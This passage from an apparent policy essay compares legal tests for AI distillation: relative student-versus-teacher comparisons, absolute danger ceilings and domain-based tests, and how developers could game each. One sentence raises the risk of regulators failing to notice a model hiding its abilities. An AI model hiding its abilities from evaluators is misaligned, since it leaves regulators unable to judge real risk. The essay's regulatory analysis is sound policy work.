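The main objection to relative tests is that a student can be less capable than a very dangerous teacher and still be dangerous. If a later teacher scored 90 on offensive cyber and its student scored 85, both a comparison of their hacking skills and the danger-threshold test would permit the student. But that student would be far more dangerous than S, which scores 38 and which both tests could bar.

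Relative tests also bar harmless models. A student with 1.7 billion parameters could be illegal because it beats a teacher with 0.7 billion, even though neither can do anything alarming.

Defenders of a relative test can reply that it is meant to limit growth. If each generation gained 8 points in cyber, as S did over T, the scores would run 30, 38, 46, 54. An absolute ceiling at 50 would not stop a model until the one that scored 54. A relative rule with a 5-point margin would stop the model that scored 38, while people still had time to study what was happening. The law would still need the absolute ceiling, because a student of a teacher at 90 could score well above 50 without breaking the relative rule.

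When there is already a ceiling, a relative test is useful to the extent that regulators doubt they have put the ceiling in the right place or can tell when a model crosses it. If they had done the first and could do the second, growth below the ceiling would be safe and there would be no reason to forbid it. But they may have set the level too high, left a danger off the list or failed to notice a model hiding its abilities. Existing thresholds are rough, so some extra protection seems reasonable, though an outright ban is harder to justify than further testing when a student trips only the relative test.

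The objection that the relative test covers only one route to growth is harder to answer. A developer who can't legally distil a model that scores 46 may be able to reach the same score with reinforcement learning and no teacher. Comparing every new model with its predecessor would close that gap, but the law would then restrict AI progress in general, and distillation would be only a small part of what it restricts.

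### How developers would respond

The all-domain test would give developers a reason to leave one minor weakness unrepaired. The average test would give them a reason to let performance in trivia and rarely used languages decline to offset gains in coding or hacking. Under the majority test, they would concentrate improvement in fewer than half of the listed domains. With seven domains, a student could make enormous gains in three and finish a fraction of a point behind its teacher in the other four.

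The any-domain test would push developers away from specialists and towards students that are slightly worse than their teachers at everything. An existing method by Yang and colleagues estimates the gap between student and teacher in each domain during training, and weakens the teaching as the gap closes. They designed it to avoid correcting a student that already does as well as its teacher, but a developer could use the same estimates to stop just short of the legal limit, and a regulator could ask to see them.

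Developers could also raise the limit by choosing a stronger teacher, though the student might improve less. In Lu and Liu's study, a teacher the same size as the student improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while a teacher with 8 billion parameters improved it by only 2.8%. Both teachers were trained on 300 billion tokens.

The danger-threshold test would have its worst effect on the leading laboratories. Once a company had built a teacher above the threshold without distillation, it could distil as many dangerous students as it liked. Rivals without such a teacher could not distil any, so each company would want to cross the threshold early.

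A ceiling on inherited compute would restrict the use of strong teachers but barely affect weak ones. Teachers with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters add very little to a student's total, so developers would have good reason to adopt methods like the one from Yu and colleagues, which every ability test except the danger-threshold test would normally bar.
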